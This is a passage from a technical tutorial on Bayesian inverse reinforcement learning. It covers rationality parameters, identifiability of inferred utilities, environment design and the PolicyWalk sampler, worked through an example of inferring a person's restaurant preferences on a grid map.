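where $s$ measures how similar two paths' features are, and the sum includes the path itself. Three near-identical paths then share roughly the probability of one. LESS predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which the data don't rule out.

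LESS isn't a safe replacement for softmax in every case. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, whichever model the demonstrators followed gave the better inferences. LESS also requires the observer to decide which features make two paths similar. In a study with a robot arm and 12 people, LESS generally gave more consistent results than softmax from a single demonstration, but less consistent ones when the researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations.

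Duplicates can affect single moves as well as whole paths. In the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, the agent can stay put or try to move in any of four directions, and a move off the edge leaves it where it is. In a corner, three of the five actions therefore have the same intended result. If staying is as good as leaving, softmax predicts that the agent will try to stay 60% of the time. Merging the three actions into one lowers this to about 33%. On Bob's map, no two moves from the same cell lead to the same place, so this problem doesn't arise there.

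### What happens when α is wrong

With unlimited data, the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a wrong $\alpha$ only rescales the inferred utilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under the softmax model, these utilities still rank all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that this guarantee doesn't extend to even small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Assuming that the agent chooses perfectly is riskier still, since that model is not robust to any misspecification, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

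The guarantee holds only if the utilities can be rescaled. An observer who fixes both the time cost and $\alpha$ sets the scale twice. Suppose the donut lover's real $\alpha$ is 1, and the observer sees him turn left beside Donut North nine times out of ten. If the observer assumes $\alpha = 5$, they infer a difference in value of 0.44 instead of 2.2. With the time cost still at 0.1, they conclude that he would walk only 2.4 extra moves to get donuts instead of salad, rather than the correct 20.

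With little data, both the size and the direction of the error matter. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people navigating 10 × 10 grids in which each cell had one of four colours and each colour had an unknown reward. They compared three observers: one who assumed $\alpha = 1$, one who knew the true value, and one who estimated it from five pieces of feedback on each of four tasks with known rewards. This third observer then saw five more pieces of feedback on the task with unknown rewards.

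The observer who estimated $\alpha$ had about the same regret as the one who knew it. Regret is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent loses by acting on the inferred rewards. The observer who assumed $\alpha = 1$ had much higher regret when the simulated people were noisier than that, but not much higher when they were more reliable. Underestimating $\alpha$ made the inferred rewards less accurate, but they still led to good behaviour.

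The asymmetry arises because the likelihood of a mistake under the true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed $\alpha$ rises, so at a high $\alpha$ one careless move can nearly rule them out. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that if the person never errs, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any assumed $\alpha$. The proof leaves out the softmax denominators, and the claim is false in general. For example, someone who values Italian food at 0.8 and French at 0.6 and never errs will always pick Italian. At $\alpha = 1$, his true utilities give that choice a probability of 0.55, while utilities of 1 and 0 give it 0.73.

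Other studies support the advice to err on the low side. Brown and Niekum sought an upper limit on how much worse a learned policy would be than the best one, using 200 random 9 × 9 grids and a demonstrator who made a random move 20% of the time. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable limits, but at 50 the limit was often too low because the method treated the random moves as deliberate. Earlier papers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators.

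In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues paired four kinds of gridworld agent, from random to optimal, with four assumed values of $\alpha$, and repeated the test with 30 random seeds. They measured how much probability the learner assigned to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed an $\alpha$ below the true value. A low $\alpha$ keeps the posterior closer to the prior, so a few misleading moves distort it less. Across all amounts of data, slightly underestimating $\alpha$ seemed safer than overestimating it.

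The experiments of Virk and colleagues seem to point the other way. They simulated games with 10,000 observed rounds and a true $\alpha$ of 0.5, and measured the distance between the inferred and true feature weights:

| Assumed $\alpha$ | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 (too high) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 0.25 (too low) | 1.04 |
| Estimated with the weights | 0.12 |

The true weights had a length of 1. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the inferred weights, which puts them about 0.5 from the truth, while halving $\alpha$ doubles them, which puts them about 1.0 away. Nearly all of this error is in the scale, which doesn't affect which option the observer thinks is better. The joint estimate did well because the method was given the true length of the weights.

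Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already inferred $\alpha$ and the rewards together for a single agent. They gave $\alpha$ a gamma prior with a mean of 1, and fixed the scale of the rewards with a prior that kept each reward between 0 and 1. They tested the method on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The policies it produced satisfied the demonstrator's preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, did not improve on the demonstrator on average.

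This is good evidence that joint inference works, but weaker evidence that inferring $\alpha$ caused the improvement. The earlier methods also differed in their priors and likelihoods, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis didn't report results for their own method with $\alpha$ fixed.

Real people may not have a single $\alpha$. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to demonstrate routes on a grid with deliberately slippery controls and to compare pairs of finished routes. Estimating $\alpha$ improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which were close to optimal. Estimating $\alpha$ can also help somewhat when a person's errors aren't random. With simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to extreme rewards, it reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew exactly how they erred. A badly chosen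 default can make inference much worse in such cases. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming softmax choice with $\alpha = 10$ harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the same person a separate noise parameter for each feature of the task. After the robot asks for demonstrations that attend to a neglected feature, it assigns that feature a high noise parameter value in the new demonstrations and the others a low one, while assuming that the underlying reward function hasn't changed. Under this model, Bob could be careful about what he eats and careless about how far he walks.

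## When different utilities explain the same path, and which observations tell them apart

After Bob's walk to Donut South, the donut lover is the most probable of the three candidates at every value of $\alpha$ above 0. He is no longer the most probable if the observer adds a fourth candidate, a Bob who likes every restaurant equally but hates walking. This Bob values every restaurant at 1 and each move at −1.

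Donut South is one move closer than the next nearest restaurants, so for the walk-averse Bob, going left at the start has a utility advantage of 1. At $\alpha = 1$, he goes left with probability 0.73, compared with 0.52 for the donut lover. If all four candidates have a prior probability of one quarter, then after the walk the walk-averse Bob has a posterior probability of 0.47 and the donut lover 0.34.

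Suppose Bob starts another evening in the cell just above Noodle, with the same eight-move limit. Going down takes him into Noodle in one move. Going left takes him back through the junction to Donut North in five. Going up takes him along the eastern street to Veg in five moves or Donut North in seven. The donut lover goes left first with probability 0.49. The walk-averse Bob does so with probability 0.018, because every alternative to Noodle takes at least four extra moves.

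| Candidate | Left from the office | Posterior | Left from above Noodle | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.525 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Veg lover | 0.154 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Noodle lover | 0.130 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Walk-averse | 0.731 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

If Bob had gone straight into Noodle, the walk-averse candidate would have risen to 0.80 instead.

More evenings from the office would also separate the two leading candidates, but slowly. The donut-loving Bob sometimes ends up at Donut North, three times as often as the walk-averse Bob. If Bob does love donuts, each evening from the office adds 0.25 on average to the log-odds of that explanation over walk-aversion. The first move from above Noodle adds 2.7 on average, about as much as ten such evenings.

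### When the agent never makes a mistake

If Bob always chooses perfectly, repeating the walk from the office doesn't help at all, because both candidates go to Donut South every time. Write $D$, $V$ and $N$ for the values of the three foods and $t$ for the time cost. The walk to Donut South then tells the observer only that no other walk is better:

$$D-4t \ge D-5t, \qquad D-4t \ge N-5t, \qquad D-4t \ge V-7t.$$

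These simplify to $t \ge 0$, $N \le D+t$ and $V \le D+3t$. The donut lover and the walk-averse Bob both satisfy them. So does a Bob who prefers noodles to donuts by 0.5 but has a time cost of 1.

Ng and Russell derived the general version of these inequalities in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an agent that receives a reward $R(s)$ on arriving in state $s$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ everywhere, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The total reward from each state onwards, $W$, satisfies $W = R + \gamma P_\pi W$, so $W = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when its own next move is at least as good as any other:

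$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Setting $R = 0$ turns this into $0 \ge 0$, which is true for every policy in every environment. An agent that cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any behaviour, so perfect choices can never rule out $R = 0$. Softmax choices can, because how often the agent makes each choice depends on its utilities. A Bob who cared about nothing would end up at Noodle on 25% of evenings, whereas the donut lover goes there on 6%.

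Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that comes from how one writes the rewards from ambiguity that further experiments could remove. Changing the scale of the rewards doesn't affect a perfect agent's behavior. Neither does adding a constant to all of them in the environments they consider, because the agent collects rewards forever. They therefore rescale each reward function to run from 0 to 1 and try to identify only that version. Bob's walk, however, ends at a restaurant, so adding 0.2 per move would turn his time cost into a bonus for walking further.

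### Moving utility along the path

Even if the observer knows exactly how often a noisy agent takes each action, different utility functions can fit equally well. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to construct them called potential shaping. It starts by assigning any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the process has ended. The new utility of a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

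$$U'(s,a,s') = U(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Bob's walks have no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so he gains the potential of each cell when he enters it and loses the same amount when he leaves. Over a whole walk, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting cell, which is the same for every walk from there. The values of all his actions in a given cell therefore shift by the same amount, and his softmax probabilities don't change.

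The shaped utility function can look very different from the original. Suppose each street cell's potential is its value to the donut lover. After shaping, Bob gets no reward for food and no general penalty for walking. He is penalized only for going up at the start (−0.1), turning right at the junction (−2.0) and walking on past Donut North (−2.2). With these utilities, he makes every choice with the same probability as the donut lover, so observing him on this map could not distinguish the two, however many evenings we watched.

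The observer in the restaurant problem avoids this by assigning utilities to types of food and the same time cost to every move, which rules out a dislike of one particular corner. With $\alpha$ known and unlimited evening trips from the office to watch, the observer could then determine Bob's time cost and the differences between his values for the three foods. The observer could not determine how much Bob values dinner over going hungry, because he always eats.

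### How much a known policy determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the complete set of utility functions that fit a given softmax policy. They use log-sum-exp values, so $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log C(a \mid s)$, where $C(a \mid s)$ is again the probability of the action. The action value is also the utility of the move plus the discounted value of what follows, so

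$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log C(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right side of the equation except $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of $V$ gives exactly one utility function that produces the observed policy. You can also see this by counting. A grid with 20 cells and four moves per cell has 80 utilities, one for each move in each cell. The choice probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per cell, or 60 in total. That leaves 20 free, one value of $V$ for each cell.

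The same ambiguity arises if the agent's action values assume it will play perfectly afterwards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that both kinds of softmax policy determine the utility function up to potential shaping and one further change, which matters only if utility can depend on where a move happens to lead. In that case, raising the utility of one outcome and lowering that of another leaves the policy unchanged, as long as the move's average utility stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't determine the utility of actions the agent has zero probability of taking.

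Assuming that utility depends only on the state can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one move from some common state. When moves are deterministic, a single softmax policy determines a state-only utility up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. If we colour a square grid like a chessboard, chains of links connect all the cells of the same colour, because two cells that share a neighbour are linked. The two colours stay separate unless the agent can sometimes stay where it is. In many gridworlds a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place, which is enough to link black cells with white ones.

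### What a second environment or discount rate adds

An action value combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later, which is the difficulty behind Cao and colleagues' result. An observer can separate the two by watching someone with the same tastes who cares less about the future. Suppose Bob can go through a restaurant door or sit on a bench worth 0. The doorway gives him $u$ at once, and the meal gives him $m$ one step later. At $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds of going in are $u + \gamma m$. If they are 2.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$, Bob may care only about the meal ($m = 3$) or only about the doorway ($u = 2.7$). For someone with Bob's tastes but $\gamma = 0.5$, the log-odds would be 1.5 if only the meal matters and 2.7 if only the doorway does.

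Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount rates, or in two environments, determines its utility function up to a constant if the two differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If shaping the utility function with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new function, the observer can't rule that function out.

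In a numerical test with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted rewards to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy but were wrong. After they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. For $n$ states, each environment has $n$ unknown values of $V$. The two resulting formulas for $U(s,a)$ must agree, which gives one linear equation for every state and action. The utility function is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank $2n-1$:

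$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1,$$

where $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The missing rank of 1 corresponds to the constant.

In tests on a 100-cell gridworld, the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbour instead of the intended cell. Watching one agent with 20% random movement and another with 40% was enough to recover every reward up to a constant. Keeping the movement the same and changing the discount factor also worked. These tests used exact policies. When the policies are estimated, two environments that are too similar can magnify small errors into large ones, even if they satisfy the condition for recovering the rewards.

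Some features of an agent's utility remain hidden no matter how many environments we observe it in. For example, Rolland and colleagues gave the gridworld a wind that pushes the agent one cell in a random direction. If the agent enjoys a north wind for its own sake, its choices won't show this, because it can't influence the wind.

A deadline can replace the second agent. With one move left, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate utility and any known final reward, but its earlier choices also depend on future utility, so we can learn about both from the same agent. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that these choices can determine a utility function that stays the same over time when moves have predictable outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes. If an agent starts in the corner of a 10 × 10 grid, where it can also wait, a deadline of 19 steps is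 enough because the farthest cell is 18 moves away.

If the agent cannot wait, the chessboard colouring creates ambiguity here too. Every move takes the agent from a black cell to a white one or back, so its choices don't affect the colour of its cell at each step. If there is no discounting, the observer could add 1 to the utility of every black cell and subtract 1 from every white one without changing any of the agent's choices.

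### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues argue that the observer needs to identify the utility function only as far as its intended use requires. Suppose a friend wants to recommend a restaurant to Bob. When Bob is at the office, Donut South is the best recommendation for both the donut lover and the walk-averse Bob. When he is in the cell above Noodle, the best recommendation depends on which one he is. Sending the donut lover to Noodle instead of Donut North reduces his utility by 1.6, and sending the walk-averse Bob to Donut North instead of Noodle reduces his by 4.

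The route-minded Bob shows why a utility function that fits the choices on one map perfectly may not predict those on another. Suppose Noodle and Donut North swap buildings. At the junction, the donut lover now turns right 88% of the time, because the donuts are that way. An observer who had inferred a dislike of turning right would still predict that he goes up 88% of the time.

The same shaping would have been harmless if the observer had kept the potentials separate instead of turning them into dislikes of particular moves. Cao and colleagues note that potential shaping preserves the best policy under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. After the swap, Bob would lose 2.0 on entering the noodle shop from beside the old Donut North and gain 2.0 on entering the doughnut shop from above the old Noodle, so he would correctly turn right. The dislikes fail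 because the observer calculated them from where each move used to lead.

Letting utility depend on the outcome of a move solves only part of the problem. Nobody on the old map could enter a noodle shop from beside Donut North, so the old walks don't limit the utility of that move. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still assign any average utility to each move whose transition probabilities have changed. This result depends on allowing a separate utility for every combination of state, action and next state. Bob's food values rule out most of that freedom, because noodles are worth the same to him whichever way he enters the shop.

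Sometimes an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the utility function. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition: if watching an agent in the new environment would not narrow down the utility function any further, then every function that fits the old behaviour gives the right policy there. In their windy gridworld, they inferred rewards from four agents, each with a different distribution of wind directions. The inferred rewards were still wrong, but they produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

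### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can influence where the agent acts can set up a situation that reveals more about its utility function. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. The agent may also like another cell, $y$, which lies on some of these paths. The observer can add walls so that reaching $x$ takes 11 steps and reaching $y$ takes four. If the agent now goes to $y$, the observer learns that it likes $y$ and something about how much.

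If the observer could choose any transition probabilities, a few experiments would be enough to estimate every cell's utility. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst cells by having the agent choose between pairs of cells, with many pairs in the same experiment. Then, in each remaining cell, they let the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst cell. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the cell's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the remaining range for all the cells at once, so the number required grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ cells and an error of $\varepsilon$. For 100 cells and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments suffice. The method requires the agent to choose perfectly and the observer to see its whole policy in each experiment.

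Moving walls is more realistic than offering gambles between distant cells. In a simulation, Amin and Singh gave an agent on a 10 × 10 grid a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. Their program chose each new maze to rule out as large a share as possible of the reward functions that still fitted. They measured the largest error in any cell, averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Largest error |
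|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | above 5 |
| Best method using random mazes, after 25 mazes | 0.97 |
| Chosen mazes, after 16 | 0.97 |
| Chosen mazes, after 25 | 0.27 |

Ruling out many reward functions isn't useful if they all recommend the same behaviour. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment where uncertainty about the rewards would do the most harm. For each possible environment $T$, they find the policy $\pi$ with the smallest expected loss under the current posterior, and then choose the environment where this smallest loss is largest:

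$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \text{posterior}}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

Here $V^*_{R,T}$ is the utility of the best policy if $R$ is the true reward function, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the utility of $\pi$.

We apply this criterion after Bob's first walk to Donut South, using the posterior over all four candidates. At the office, the best single recommendation is Donut South, with an expected loss of 0.33. From above Noodle, the best recommendation is Noodle, with an expected loss of 0.71. We therefore choose the starting point above Noodle, where the donut lover and the walk-averse Bob want different things.

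Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method in a maze with three goals and several patches of lava. The simulated expert goes to the nearest goal, so watching it repeatedly in one maze reveals only that goal. After the expert had walked twice through each of three chosen mazes, their program had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. Placing obstacles randomly gave worse results, and some random mazes had no route to a goal.

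They also tried a related method on larger simulated control tasks. They trained a new agent on the inferred rewards in environments where they had not observed the expert, and scored it from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (the expert):

| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
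| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Observing the expert in several environments helped in nearly every case, but choosing those environments carefully helped only in the maze and for Swimmer. On Swimmer, copying the expert did far better than inferring its rewards, because the copied behaviour still worked when the simulated body and gravity changed.

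Sometimes the observer can't change the map but can ask what the agent would do in a particular cell. An earlier method by Lopes and colleagues chooses the cell where the agent's action is most uncertain. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the cell where a wrong guess could lose the most reward. They draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate how much the current best policy would lose under each one when starting from each cell, and choose the cell with the largest loss at, say, the 95th percentile. They stop asking when that loss falls below a chosen limit.

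In one of the small gridworlds used by Brown and colleagues, the agent has to cross a blue cell from every position on the right-hand side, so knowing the value of blue wouldn't change its route. The uncertainty-based method still selects two questions about that area. The second question selected by Brown and colleagues' method is about a position beside a yellow cell, which the agent could avoid. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, their method reduced the loss faster than the uncertainty-based one. When the demonstrator criticised whole walks instead of naming single actions, a method based on expected information learned more per question than theirs, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for theirs.

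Asking Bob to compare pieces of a path can reveal things about his utility that no walk on the same map can. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who makes such comparisons with softmax noise and a known $\alpha$. Unlimited comparisons determine the utility of every possible move, including the constant. The route-minded Bob would be indifferent between stepping into Donut North and not moving, while the donut lover would strongly prefer stepping in. The pieces have to be short enough, because if Bob compares only complete walks from the office, the potentials cancel as before.

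In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning still leaves the reward function ambiguous when the human and the robot share only one task. The observer therefore needs a second environment even when the agent cooperates.

### Reporting every utility function that fits

An observer can report every utility function that fits the observed choices, which researchers call the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one function or assigning probabilities. For a perfect Bob who walks from the office to Donut South, this set is given by $t \ge 0$, $N \le D+t$ and $V \le D+3t$. If he also walks from above Noodle to Donut North, the observer can add $N \le D-4t$ and $V \le D$, which exclude the walk-averse Bob. The set also shows when the data leave a question open. After the first walk alone, for example, Bob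 would enter Noodle from the cell above it under some utility functions in the set and walk away from it under others.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct these sets of utility functions from the behaviour of people who make mistakes, without assuming softmax choice. The observer specifies an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps every utility function under which the shortfall is within that limit. With several people, the observer keeps only the functions that satisfy every person's limit.

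A slightly wrong choice can be more informative than a perfect one. Suppose Bob goes from the office to Donut North, and the observer is sure that he gave up at most 0.2 of utility. Comparing this walk with the other three gives

$$t \le 0.2, \qquad N \le D+0.2, \qquad V \le D+2t+0.2.$$

Only the donut lover remains of the four candidates. This walk rules out the walk-averse Bob because passing the nearer shop would have lowered his utility by 1. The perfect walk to Donut South could not rule him out. Under softmax choice with $\alpha = 1$, the same walk that leaves only the donut lover gives that candidate a posterior probability of only 0.58.

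Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, as one would expect from adding constraints. They also give a condition under which it must shrink. The new person has to spend enough time on actions that nobody had taken before, and the limit on that person's mistakes has to be small. If 30% of the new behaviour is on such actions and the earlier demonstrators had used 12 combinations of state and action, a limit below 0.3/12 = 0.025 is sufficient. (They fix the scale by making all the rewards non-negative with a total of 1, so 0.025 is less strict than it looks.)

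The method can work even if no demonstrator behaves almost perfectly. If the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough, and the declared limits are close to their actual shortfalls, the constraints can exclude every reward function under which the true optimal policy would do badly. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error of the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small. Their gridworld experiments agree with the theory.

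A utility function with equal rewards everywhere always remains in the set, as it does for a perfect agent, so an observer who needs a single utility function still needs a criterion for choosing one. The guarantees also hold only if the declared limits are true. At $\alpha = 1$, a Veg lover ends up at Donut North on one evening in ten and gives up 1.8 of utility. With a limit of 0.2, the observer would exclude his true utility function after one such evening, and no later walk could restore it.

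## Computing the posterior when there are too many candidates to list

A program can score three candidate utility functions, or even 10,000, by planning for each one in turn. This takes too long when every cell has its own utility. A 5 × 5 grid with ten possible utilities per cell has $10^{25}$ candidates, and each needs its own planning run to produce action values. A computer that completed a million runs per second would take about 300 billion years.

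The usual solution is to sample utility functions at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. If doughnuts are Bob's favourite food in 700 of 1,000 samples, the probability that he likes them best is about 0.70. If the samples are independent, the standard error is 0.014, however many candidates there are. Sampling is difficult, though, because the distribution is too large to write down.

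### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir solve this with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program takes a random walk through the candidates and spends more time at the more probable ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with a random reward vector $R$, which has one number per cell, each a multiple of a step size $\delta$. Compute the optimal policy $\pi$ for it.
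2. Propose a neighbour $\tilde R$, which differs from $R$ by one step in one cell.
3. Compute the action values of $\pi$ under $\tilde R$. If no action in any state is better than the one $\pi$ takes, $\pi$ is still optimal. Otherwise, replan, starting from $\pi$.
4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\,P(\tilde R \mid \text{path})/P(R \mid \text{path})\}$. If the move fails, stay at $R$ and count it again.
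5. Go back to step 2.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from step 3. For a fixed policy, action values are a linear function of the rewards, so the program can check whether the old policy is still optimal without searching for a better one. When the policy changes, it usually changes in only a few states, and replanning from the old policy is quick. Step 4 needs only a ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the sum over all $10^{25}$ candidates cancels, although the softmax denominators do not.

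We can follow a few steps on Bob's map by letting the three food values vary in increments of 1, with a uniform prior and $\alpha = 1$. Suppose Bob has walked to Donut South and the program is at the donut lover's values: 3 for donuts, 1 for Veg and 1 for Noodle. It proposes raising Noodle to 2. The old policy is still optimal and Bob still goes left at the start with probability 0.525, so the program accepts the change. Raising Noodle to 3 also leaves both unchanged.

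The program then proposes raising Noodle's value from 3 to 4. Turning right at the junction is now worth 3.7 and going up only 2.7, so the program has to replan. Bob now goes left at the start with probability 0.289, compared with 0.525 when Noodle was worth 3, so the program accepts the change with probability 0.289/0.525, or 0.55. It would always accept the reverse move, so in the long run it spends 0.55 times as long with Noodle at 4 as with Noodle at 3, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

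### How long the walk takes

The samples are useful only once they no longer depend on where the walk started. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, where $N$ is the number of states. The proof requires a uniform prior on rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $R_{\max}$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. With rewards that small, the posterior is too flat for the walk to get stuck.

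"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" says the limit on $R_{\max}$ is not really a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But the limit does change the posterior, because with rewards that small and the same $\alpha$, the observer would treat the agent as almost random. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially with $N$. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee fast convergence for a fairly reliable agent on a large grid, although PolicyWalk may still work there.

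Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated agent had not finished learning and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither chose by softmax. PolicyWalk still recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

### When to use the posterior mean

Thousands of sampled reward functions are awkward to report, so Ramachandran and Amir average them. The posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. (For absolute error, it is the median.)

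The mean is also the right estimate for someone who wants to act on Bob's behalf. The expected utility of a fixed plan is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its utility under the average rewards. After Bob's walk to Donut North, the donut lover, Veg lover and noodle lover had probabilities of 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. The mean values are 2.40 for donuts, 1.38 for Veg and 1.22 for Noodle. Sending Bob to Donut South is worth 2.40 − 0.4 = 2.0, and averaging its utility over the three candidates gives the same number. So the best plan for the mean rewards is also the best plan on average, and the program needs to plan only once.

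Predicting what Bob will do requires averaging the candidates' predictions rather than their rewards, because softmax probabilities are not linear in the rewards. Averaging the three candidates' predictions gives a probability of 0.41 that Bob goes left at the start. Using the mean rewards instead would give 0.525.

### The single most probable utility function

Choi and Kim argue for reporting the reward function with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of the posterior mean. They object to the mean because it averages in countless reward functions that don't fit the observed behaviour.

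They illustrate this with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns it to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal in every state. The observer sees the agent take this action in every state and needs to infer only the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, planning with the posterior mean gives the wrong action at the left end, whereas planning with the MAP estimate gives the optimal action in every state.

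This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's result. The mean gives the best policy on average if the observer accepts the posterior, including the probability it assigns to the demonstrator having chosen badly. An observer who is sure the demonstrator was right should raise $\alpha$, which gives the inconsistent reward functions less weight.

To find the MAP estimate, Choi and Kim repeatedly adjust the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. Their program stores each policy it has computed, along with the inequalities the rewards must satisfy for that policy to be optimal, and reuses the policy whenever the new rewards satisfy them. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search may stop at a local peak, so it is worth running from several starting points.

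They compared the two estimates on grids divided into regions, with one unknown weight per region. Both methods used the same likelihood and the true Gaussian prior. The loss is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one:

| Grid | Weights | Loss, posterior mean | Loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
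| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim report no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 weights, whereas the MAP search handled both. With a uniform prior, the mean had the smaller weight error in all four comparisons and the smaller loss in one, although they say that MAP was consistently better. Some of the MAP estimate's advantage may come from the sampler. If the model is right, an accurately computed mean should have the lowest loss on average, so a loss of 2.21 suggests that the sampler had not converged or that softmax described the expert poorly.

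The MAP estimate doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Suppose the observer sees only Bob's first step up from the office. Bob is then a noodle lover with probability 0.40, a Veg lover with probability 0.39 and a donut lover with probability 0.22, so the MAP estimate is "noodle lover". If a canteen that all three types of Bob value at 2 now opens five moves from the office, the same distance as Noodle, an observer relying on MAP will still send him to Noodle. But averaged over the posterior, noodles are worth only about 1.8 to him, so the canteen is the better recommendation. Ramachandran and Amir warn that IRL posteriors typically have several peaks, which makes the highest one a poor summary.

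### ValueWalk

PolicyWalk still has to evaluate a policy for every proposal and sometimes replan. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues avoided this by reversing the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values and then works out the rewards that would produce them:

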